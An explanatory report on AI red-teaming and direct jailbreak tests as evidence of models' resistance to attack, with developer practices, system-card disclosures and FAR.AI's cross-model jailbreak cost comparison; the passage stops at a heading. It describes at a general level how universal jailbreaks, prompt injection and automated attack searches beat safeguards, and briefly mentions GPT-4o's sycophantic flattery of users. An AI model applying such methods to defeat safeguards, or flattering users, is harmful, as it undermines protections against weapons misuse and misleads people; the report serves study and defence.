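# Red-team programmes and direct adversarial tests as evidence of an AI system's resistance to attack

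## What is a red-team programme, and what is a direct test?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. It began in military planning, moved into computer security, and is now routine among companies that build large AI models. Those companies worry about misuse, such as a user getting a chatbot to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. They also use red-teaming to reassure people. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers often advertise new products as red-teamed before release.

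A red-team programme is a developer's organised effort to find weaknesses in its own AI system, using in-house or invited attackers. A direct adversarial test is an experiment in which someone attacks a specified system under stated conditions and records how often the attacks succeed, or what resources a successful attack requires. The two overlap because a developer can run direct tests as part of its programme. Most of the difficulty in using red-teaming as evidence arises because an outsider can know that a company has a programme without knowing the result of any test.

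### From war games to chatbots

Accounts of the name differ a little. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on the subject, dates the phrase to the 1960s and derives the colour from the Soviet Red Army (interview in The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*). Either way, in American Cold War simulations "red team" came to mean the people on one's own side who play the enemy.

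Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams on classified systems. By the 1990s, organisations were hiring outside specialists to attack their own systems. A red team in this sense tries to break into a network as a real intruder would, while a blue team defends it.

In AI, "red-teaming" has taken on a looser meaning. It now covers activities ranging from crowdworkers typing rude questions to professional intruders trying to steal a model, and people still disagree about where it stops. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make large language models misbehave. The milder tasks included getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an article from CSET,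 a research centre at Georgetown University. Nobody had to break into anything, and some experts thought the exercise was closer to stress-testing software than to a cyberattack. The article concludes that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure, because organisations mean different things by the word.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained neural network, and a system is the product a company builds with it. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, makes this distinction in its key terms. Both users and attackers interact with the system.

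*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards, or protective measures, that a well-defended system might have. Its hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, screens each request, and another reviews the request together with the answer. Users have to prove who they are, so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account. The developer suspends or bans people who keep sending suspicious requests, pays for reports of successful attacks, and retrains the model and the classifiers on those reports every 24 hours. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards into those that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep the user out altogether, and those that keep the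 other defences working over time.

A test result for one component may be wrong about the whole product. When Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers, one report at first looked like a complete break. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced it to an implementation error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault. A test of the bare model can also understate the product's resistance, since filters may catch what the model says when it gives in.

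### The vocabulary of an attack

A harmless case helps with the terms. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel.

A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Here it would be any wording that makes the bot name the murderer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a request the system would refuse into a different prompt, or changes the system's settings, so that the system complies.

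A **universal jailbreak** is one jailbreak that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. In the bookshop, a universal jailbreak is a single trick that works across the shelf, while an ordinary one might spoil one book. The distinction matters because serious misuse usually takes many questions. But "most" has no agreed value. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, restate that definition as "a majority". Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set the bar at more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. Clymer and colleagues give no percentage but want the answers to match what an unrestricted model would give. A trick that spoils 60 novels out of 100 is universal if the threshold is a bare majority, but not if it is 75%.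 A claim that "no universal jailbreak was found" should therefore state the threshold used.

A **threat model** is a description of who attacks, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. One threat model for the bookshop is a bored customer with a free evening and access to the public chat window. Another is a rival bookseller with programmers and a thousand accounts. The rival may break the bot within an hour even if the customer can't.

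**Fixed and adaptive attacks** differ in whether the attacker learns from the target. Someone who writes fifty questions in advance and sends them unchanged is making a fixed attack, even if the list includes follow-up questions. The attack would be adaptive if they read each refusal and reworded the next question in response. Timm and colleagues make the same distinction but call the attacks "static" and "dynamic". In their terms, using an AI model to rewrite a prompt makes an attack dynamic only if the rewriting responds to what the target did.

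The **judge** is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The bookshop could ask somebody who has read the novels, or run a program that searches each reply for the murderer's name. The program is cheaper but makes silly mistakes. It would count "I can't tell you whether it was the butler" as a success, and would miss a reply that identified the butler by describing him. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate the judge from the criterion the tester cares about, which the judge often approximates poorly.

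The **attack success rate** is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. If an attacker asks about 50 novels once each and learns ten endings, the rate is 20%. That figure depends on the choice of novels, the number of tries per novel and the judge. If the attacker gets ten tries per novel, and a novel counts as spoiled when any try works, the rate will probably rise even though the bot hasn't changed. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such a rate with the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors run a trial to learn about patients in general, not only about those enrolled, and an attack success rate likewise estimates how a system would fare against a wider range of attacks than those tried.

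### Existence, conduct and outcome

With these terms it is possible to separate three things that a developer might tell the public.

The least informative claim about red-teaming is that a programme exists. A developer can truthfully say "We red-teamed this model before release" after six months of professional attacks or after one afternoon of casual prompting.

More useful is an account of how the programme ran: who attacked, for how long, with what tools and rewards, and against which version. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes a list of questions of this kind, among them what artefact the exercise evaluates, what threat model it probes and what would count as success. Clymer and colleagues go further and set out what would have to be true before a red-team result could support a claim about safety in deployment:

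- The forbidden requests resemble the ones that real misusers would make.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product.
- The red-teamers are on average more competent than the people the developer fears, with competitive resources and a good reason to try hard.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in use.

Zenko's experience with corporate security suggests that such conditions are often not met. He told The Parallax that the scope of a test is often "so narrow as to be pointless", and that staff who should not know about the test get a warning beforehand.

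A direct test provides evidence of outcomes, meaning what happened when somebody attacked this system in a particular way. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same fixed attacks against four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each. Of the three kinds of evidence, outcomes are the closest to what an outsider wants to know, but interpreting them requires an account of how the test was conducted. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one could mean either that the system is strong or that the attacker was weak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says of the models that resisted the attacks that the result "is not a certificate of safety".

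### How a programme is supposed to produce resistance

Red-teaming makes a product harder to break only if someone looks for a weakness and finds it, the developer repairs it, the repair holds, and customers use the repaired version. Any of these steps can fail while the programme still appears to be working.

Testers find little that they weren't asked to look for. A failure that involved no attacker illustrates this. OpenAI released an update to its GPT‑4o model that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had discussed the risk for some time but had no specific evaluation tracking it before deployment.

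The same episode shows that testers can notice a problem without identifying it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* counts that unease among the signs of a premature release. The result of a deliberate attack also depends on the attacker's skill. Cunningham and colleagues describe a paid bounty programme in which participants attacked one version of their defence. None found one jailbreak that made the model answer every target question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

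Red-teaming makes a system safer only if someone acts on the findings. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the problems that red-teamers report, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Without this process, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also accept, reasonably, that a developer need not fix everything, so a programme can report many problems and still leave many of them unfixed.

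A repair may not hold, because attackers adapt to it. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers with promising results. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found these classifiers vulnerable to two families of attack and built a new design to resist them. Even a system that does not change becomes more exposed over time. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that new ways around safeguards emerge during deployment and more people try them.

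The version of an AI system on sale may differ from the version that testers approved. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute could not verify how well the final configuration resisted attack because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

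The chance of failure compounds across the five steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of succeeding for a given weakness if the earlier steps succeeded. The programme then has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of removing that weakness from the product. A system may also resist attack for other reasons, such as a good original design, but the programme did not cause that resistance.

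### How far a piece of evidence should move an outsider

The standard tool for weighing such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against its rival by this ratio gives the updated odds.

A CSET survey of red-teaming software tools uses bank vaults to explain red-teaming. Suppose a vault is either sound or weak, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 95% of banks with sound vaults hire professional burglars to test them, and 90% of banks with weak vaults do the same. On learning that a bank has hired burglars, the observer has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 90, about 1.06, and should raise the probability of a sound vault from 50% to roughly 51%. The hiring is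 very weak evidence of a sound vault because both kinds of bank hire burglars at nearly the same rate.

Suppose burglars given a week fail against 90% of sound vaults and 30% of weak ones. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability that the vault is sound rises from 50% to 75%. If they get in, the ratio is 10 to 70, or one seventh, and the probability falls to 12.5%. The value of a failed burglary as evidence depends heavily on the 30%, which reflects how good the burglars are. If they couldn't open weak vaults either, the ratio would move back towards 1.

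Red-teaming helps AI developers find weaknesses so that they can fix them, much as a bank might hire burglars to learn which locks to replace. In *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe its goal as identifying failures and then finding fixes for them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes doing this with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers. The testers found attacks, reported them and worked with the developers on repairs. Such work can make a product considerably harder to attack while telling the public little more than that the testing took place.

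## How do developers run red-team programmes, and what do they publish?

Three large AI developers have described in some detail how they red-team their products. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe the outside testers OpenAI has recruited since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's in-house red team ran between 2021 and October 2024. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of testing by two government institutes. Each company is writing about its own work, so these documents are better evidence of what a programme should look like than of how carefully the companies carry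 it out.

### From choosing threats to deciding on release

A programme begins with a decision about which harms to look for. At OpenAI, internal teams usually make the initial choice, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to be good at. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to start from a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. OpenAI's priorities differ by product. For GPT-4 they included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking by the model itself, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 the company was more concerned with disinformation and bias. Microsoft's team starts from the damage an attacker could do and works back to how they might do it. Google DeepMind has a standing list, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four domains of severe risk: information about chemical, biological,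 radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation.

The threats a developer chooses to test largely determine whom it recruits. OpenAI considers testers' profession, education, age, location and languages. Testers need expertise to judge answers as well as to get them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where they had to ask specialists. Such specialists will become harder to find, because as models get better at a science, testers must know more to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives outside testers an unfair advantage in research or business.

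Next, the developer decides which version the testers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options:

- **A pre-release model without safeguards** can reveal early what the model is capable of, but it is awkward to use and unlike anything customers will get.
- **A pre-release model with some safeguards** lets testers try its refusals, though it still does not match the product.
- **A pre-release model with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system** comes closer, but may lack the monitoring and account bans that follow misuse.
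- **The released product** has all its defences, but by then the public is already using it.

A developer therefore can't test exactly what customers will use before it is released. Any earlier test uses a substitute version, and an outsider needs to know how closely that version matched the released one.

Testers can explore freely or follow set threat models and a fixed reporting format. Much of their work is less technical than academic research on attacks would suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. When they tested a model that accepts both images and text, the image input was much more vulnerable than the text input. In another operation, they found a serious flaw outside the AI model. A video-processing service relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software, which might have let an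 attacker reach the company's internal resources. The service's developers updated the software and isolated it from the network.

Testers then write up their findings. A typical OpenAI record contains the prompt, the response, a category, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for the rating. Somebody at the company must then decide whether the response broke a rule, but sometimes no rule covers it. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI built defences against this and a test to detect it.

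Cybersecurity tests are harder to grade because the same answer may be harmless or dangerous depending on who asked. Anthropic blocked its Claude Fable 5 model from helping with penetration testing and similar work, which security professionals do every day, until it could better limit access to trusted users. A tester who gets such help has beaten the safeguards under that policy, but the same exchange would count as ordinary use under a more permissive one.

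Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and separate product teams have the staff and budget to deal with them. The company put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles.

OpenAI also turns findings into automated tests that it can rerun with little effort. For DALL-E 3, staff took prompts from the red-teamers, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or safely rewrote each one. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Developers can use such reruns to check that old attacks have stopped working, but not to discover new ones.

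An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, illustrates the later steps. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants, including one with the biological safety classifiers switched off. That variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although comparable early versions of previous models had refused them. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the task. SecureBio filed its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release.

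The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. Someone testing only the finished product would have missed the fault, because the classifiers were blocking requests that the model itself had mostly stopped refusing. SecureBio found it because OpenAI let it test the model without the classifiers. The retest is good evidence that OpenAI corrected the behaviour SecureBio reported, but weaker evidence about differently worded requests, because it used the same task.

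The method documents offer the least guidance on the last step, deciding whether to release. Ahmad and colleagues list four key steps in a campaign, ending with analysing the data and creating new tests. None commits the company to stopping a launch over any particular finding. They acknowledge this gap in their conclusion, writing that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some accountability for the risks it uncovers.

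### What each kind of attacker is good at finding

In-house teams can start earliest and have the most access. Ahmad and colleagues recommend them for initial testing of a model and for work that outsiders can't do because of intellectual property or legal constraints. Staff who know the whole product are well placed to find faults like the one in Microsoft's video service. The drawback is that in-house teams might have to oppose their own employer's launch.

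Invited experts supply knowledge that the developer lacks. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, and it has used outsiders who know a region's politics or a branch of law. Another reason to invite outsiders is that their independence reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest", according to Ahmad and colleagues.

Paid bug bounties, which reward anyone who reports a working attack, draw on a much larger pool of people. In Anthropic's experience, they produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. This seems plausible because bounty hunters who don't know how the defences work will probably try what has worked elsewhere, and enough of them doing so will test a wide range of attacks.

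Automation lets red teams test at a larger scale. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free toolkit, can generate variations on a prompt, run known attack strategies and score the replies. It helps to repeat prompts because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one refusal shows little about how often it will refuse. In a study of gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times. Automation can also find serious attacks. OpenAI says intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve the defences of GPT-5.6. People still have to decide what to look for and check the scores on specialised subjects.

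Government testers combine technical skill with knowledge of national security. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute unusually deep access to its safety classifiers. Their testers received prototypes before launch and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. They could read internal documents on the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and exactly which requests Anthropic prohibits. They could also see the classifiers' scores during testing, which showed whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to succeeding. Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact at critical times.

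The institutes found weaknesses in the classifiers both before and after Anthropic deployed them. Some early versions were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead a model. One such vulnerability let requests bypass detection entirely, and Anthropic patched it. Disguised requests also got past the classifiers. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences when it published its account in September 2025.

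Testers with help such as live classifier scores, which criminals don't get, might succeed far sooner than an ordinary attacker would. If these testers fail, that is more reassuring than a failure by an outsider using the public chat interface.

### An outside survey of the practice

Company documents describe only the programmes that companies are willing to discuss. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to survey the field. They searched for public reports and news stories about recent exercises and found six cases: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. They also collected 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks, and read comments from companies and others to the US standards agency, NIST. For each case, they asked what the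 exercise was for, what it tested, which risks it considered, who did the testing and with what resources, and what resulted.

Some developers ran a single round of red-teaming, while others used early results to plan further rounds. One exercise aimed specifically to assess risks to national security, but developers more often asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. They hoped that a loose brief would produce variety, but testers who were short of time sometimes kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce.

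The work called red-teaming varied widely in effort. Crowdworkers and visitors at live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. The research papers also differed in the attacker they assumed, with some considering one who could only type prompts and others one who could tamper with the model's training data.

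Three of the six cases came with public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and one of these also came with a full dataset of 38,961 attacks. No developer disclosed the full cost of its exercise. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but Feffer and colleagues often could not determine whether the developer had dealt with it adequately. They also found that most of the vulnerabilities reported by academic researchers persisted after the developer was told. In one exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make an attack less likely to succeed, but only once the researchers had published their findings, 90 days after first telling the company.

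None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to withhold its model. Their selection of cases weakens this finding, because they looked for published reports and news stories, and a company that withheld a model after a bad red-team result would have had little reason to publish a report. Six cases, mostly from 2021 to 2023, are also too few to estimate a rate. They do show that a developer can complete a red-team exercise, discover serious problems and still release the model.

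Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They note that each exercise they studied covered a limited set of vulnerabilities, and that a method that catches offensive replies may miss replies that help with phishing. They also argue that an exercise can become a stamp of approval if nobody outside the company knows what the testers found or what the company fixed. They want developers to report, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what was fixed as a result and what other tests were run.

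They question what the public can infer from red-teaming, but they do not say that it is useless. In all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

### One word for many activities

Some of the variation comes from companies using "red-teaming" to mean different things. After the 2023 DEF CON event, where volunteers attacked models only through prompts, CSET looked at what several companies had published about their own red-teaming. Google's red team also rehearsed stealing a model and planting a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. NVIDIA's red-teaming covered the whole development process and included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. A company could do all of this well without ever checking whether its chatbot resists jailbreaks,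 and it could equally test for jailbreaks well and do none of the rest.

Majumdar and colleagues think that AI companies red-team too narrowly, concentrating on faults in the model and neglecting the product, the people around it and the decisions that came before it. They want red teams to work in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They argue that testing something already built misses the original point of red-teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it.

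Majumdar and colleagues want managers and lawyers to take part in red-teaming as well as engineers. This is sensible advice for a company, but it makes the term "red-teaming" even less informative to outsiders. A firm could truthfully say it had red-teamed a product after a probing discussion of the product plan, even if nobody had attacked the product.

### Should anyone expect a certificate?

People who run these programmes can fairly answer much of the criticism by pointing out that they are trying to find flaws and get them fixed, and never offered to certify anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is completely secure, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which puts the same questions to several models so that people can compare them. A red team adapts its work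 to one product and looks for harms that no benchmark covers yet, so its results are hard to compare with those of other teams.

Judged this way, a long list of flaws is a sign that the programme is working. Asking the same programme to produce a public verdict could harm it, because engineers who expect a published grade have a reason to keep quiet about weak spots. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from Wood and Duggan, who wrote in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the vulnerabilities they know of.

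The reply is right about what programmes are for, but it doesn't answer the charge of security theatre, which is about how companies use red-teaming in public. Anyone who relies on this reply can't also cite a programme as proof of resistance, but developers still do. Ahmad and colleagues list greater public trust among the benefits of red-teaming. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessors, citing offline tests and "our program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation".

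### What system cards and testers' reports disclose

Developers make most claims about a model's resistance to attack in or alongside its system card, the document they publish with the model to describe its testing and risks. These cards have grown long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreak tests, jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on threat modelling and safeguards.

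When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The strength of this evidence depends on where the test requests came from. If OpenAI collected them from attacks that had beaten earlier models, the older model was bound to do badly on them, and the gap may be smaller for new attacks.

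Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Readers can't assume that a jailbreak result for one configuration applies to the other, so they have to check which one the testers attacked.

Reports on a particular round of outside testing, such as Anthropic's on the government institutes and SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra, can be more specific.

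| | Anthropic, September 2025 | SecureBio, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | SecureBio |
| Time | About a year of collaboration; no hours given | 18 days from first access to final report |
| Access | Unprotected to fully guarded models, internal documents, live classifier scores | Variants with all, some or none of the biological safeguards |
| Version tested | Several versions of the classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | An early variant, then updated launch candidates |
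| Weaknesses found | Five kinds, including universal jailbreaks; no count or success rate | One variant rarely refused screening-evasion requests |
| Fixes | A patch, a redesign and improved detection | An updated variant, which refused every request in the task |

Anthropic's account describes attacks in more detail and is unusually frank for a company writing about its own product. But it covers many versions over a year, and readers can't tell from it how hard the final version was to break. SecureBio's account covers less, but it ties its main finding to a particular variant and a dated exchange with OpenAI. Because SecureBio did the testing and wrote the account itself, the public doesn't depend on OpenAI to relay the findings.

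Google has drawn criticism for disclosing less. When it published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, an AI governance expert named Bankston told Fortune that the documentation was "meager" and lacked details of red-teaming. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until the model's full release. After Gemini 3 came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named its outside testers, who could otherwise have confirmed the basic facts. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives some internal safety scores and states that they come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming.

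## How is resistance tested directly, and how much do models differ?

FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers usually compare a new model only with its own predecessor. Readers then can't tell whether a rival's product would have resisted attack better. Outside testers can find out by attacking several companies' systems in the same way. Those who did so in 2026 found that some systems failed against most of the attacks and others against almost none.

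### The main designs

In the simplest direct test, the tester sends the same prompts to every model, or to one model on different dates, and counts the answers that comply. Specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 biology prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test. Some are hazardous and others harmless, so the test measures both how reliably a model refuses and how much ordinary biology it will still discuss. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores barely moved, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, almost certainly because the system had changed, since the prompts were the same.

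Repeating each prompt shows how much more often an attacker succeeds by trying again. On 3 December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena gave every model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each, in an isolated environment where the model could use tools. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, and they complied at least once in five runs with 28.8% of requests. If every request had had the same 15% chance on every run, they would have complied at least once with about 56% of requests. The actual figure was lower because models refuse some requests nearly every time and often comply with others. Knowing the single-try rate is therefore not enough to work out how often a persistent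 attacker would succeed.

An automated search uses software to generate and try attacks. The tester keeps the software and the budget constant, then counts the attempts or dollars needed to find an attack that works.

In an expert campaign, skilled people work on one system until they break it or run out of time. Resistance is naturally measured in the hours they need, such as the six that the AI Security Institute took to break GPT-5.5. Whoever runs a campaign can standardise the time and the instructions, but not the testers' skill. Some campaigns are covert. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran four such tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, recounts that all four chatbots first refused and then gave information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Four tests are enough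 to show that these products can fail, but far too few to rank them.

Public contests fix the targets and the rules and let anybody attack. *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* (Nusca, 2026) describes a $300,000 prize for people who could fool an AI agent. The organiser, the AI-testing company Gray Swan, publishes the results of its contests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and hides the models' names from contestants while they attack. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 of them broke a model, but they did so 157,308 times, or about 133 times each on average. The overall success rate of 2.8% per message therefore depends partly on the mix of beginners and experts who entered.

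A tester can use any of these designs to compare models. If all the models face the same attacks and the same judge, a large difference in results must come from the systems under attack. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models available in 2025 this way, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small model from the French company Mistral. The best-known comparison of 2026 is FAR.AI's, which also estimated the cost of the attacks.

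### How FAR.AI built its attacks

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few of their own. They adapted the public ones instead of copying them, because developers tend to block wording that has circulated widely. Of the techniques, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it in some way, 17 change its form and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

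There were too many combinations to test them all, so FAR.AI drew two samples. Software picked 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer then specified another 500, favouring techniques that had worked before and leaving out those that hadn't. Neither sample was specific to one model.

FAR.AI combined these attacks with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the goals are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the stated purpose. The other half are less technical but plainly malicious. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and mostly agreed about it, but less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and ordinary industrial knowledge overlap.

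Sending every attack with every goal to four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so FAR.AI eliminated weak attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight goals from a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It tested the rest on all 72 goals and called an attack universal if it reached a 75% success rate in at least one domain. The staging saved a great deal of money and probably lost few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage if the judge makes no mistakes.

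### What FAR.AI found

FAR.AI ran the tests through the developers' APIs in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. It found many universal jailbreaks that worked on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none that worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
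| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spend per universal jailbreak found, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Modelled cost of finding one, by domain, outside biology | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's sample was half the size. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6.3% with random search to 77% with the expert on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Across the ten model-domain pairs, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Random search, which needs no skill once the toolkit exists, was therefore a good guide to where these two models were weak.

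Biology is a large exception to these totals. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, and expert guidance found none on Grok 4.5. The expert sample had included ten that worked in biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened that defence. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. FAR.AI announced that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested", but the technical report doesn't support that claim for biology if the attack has to be universal.

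The two models that resisted attack did so in different ways. FAR.AI first sent each goal ten times without a jailbreak. Anthropic's system blocked all of these requests before Claude Fable 5 wrote anything. OpenAI's system blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks at that stage, but at most a fifth of those in the other domains. In those other domains, GPT-5.6 Sol itself almost always declined to help. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 goals without a jailbreak.

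Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning setting throughout, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put the two models that resisted the attacks at a disadvantage.

### What the dollar figures mean

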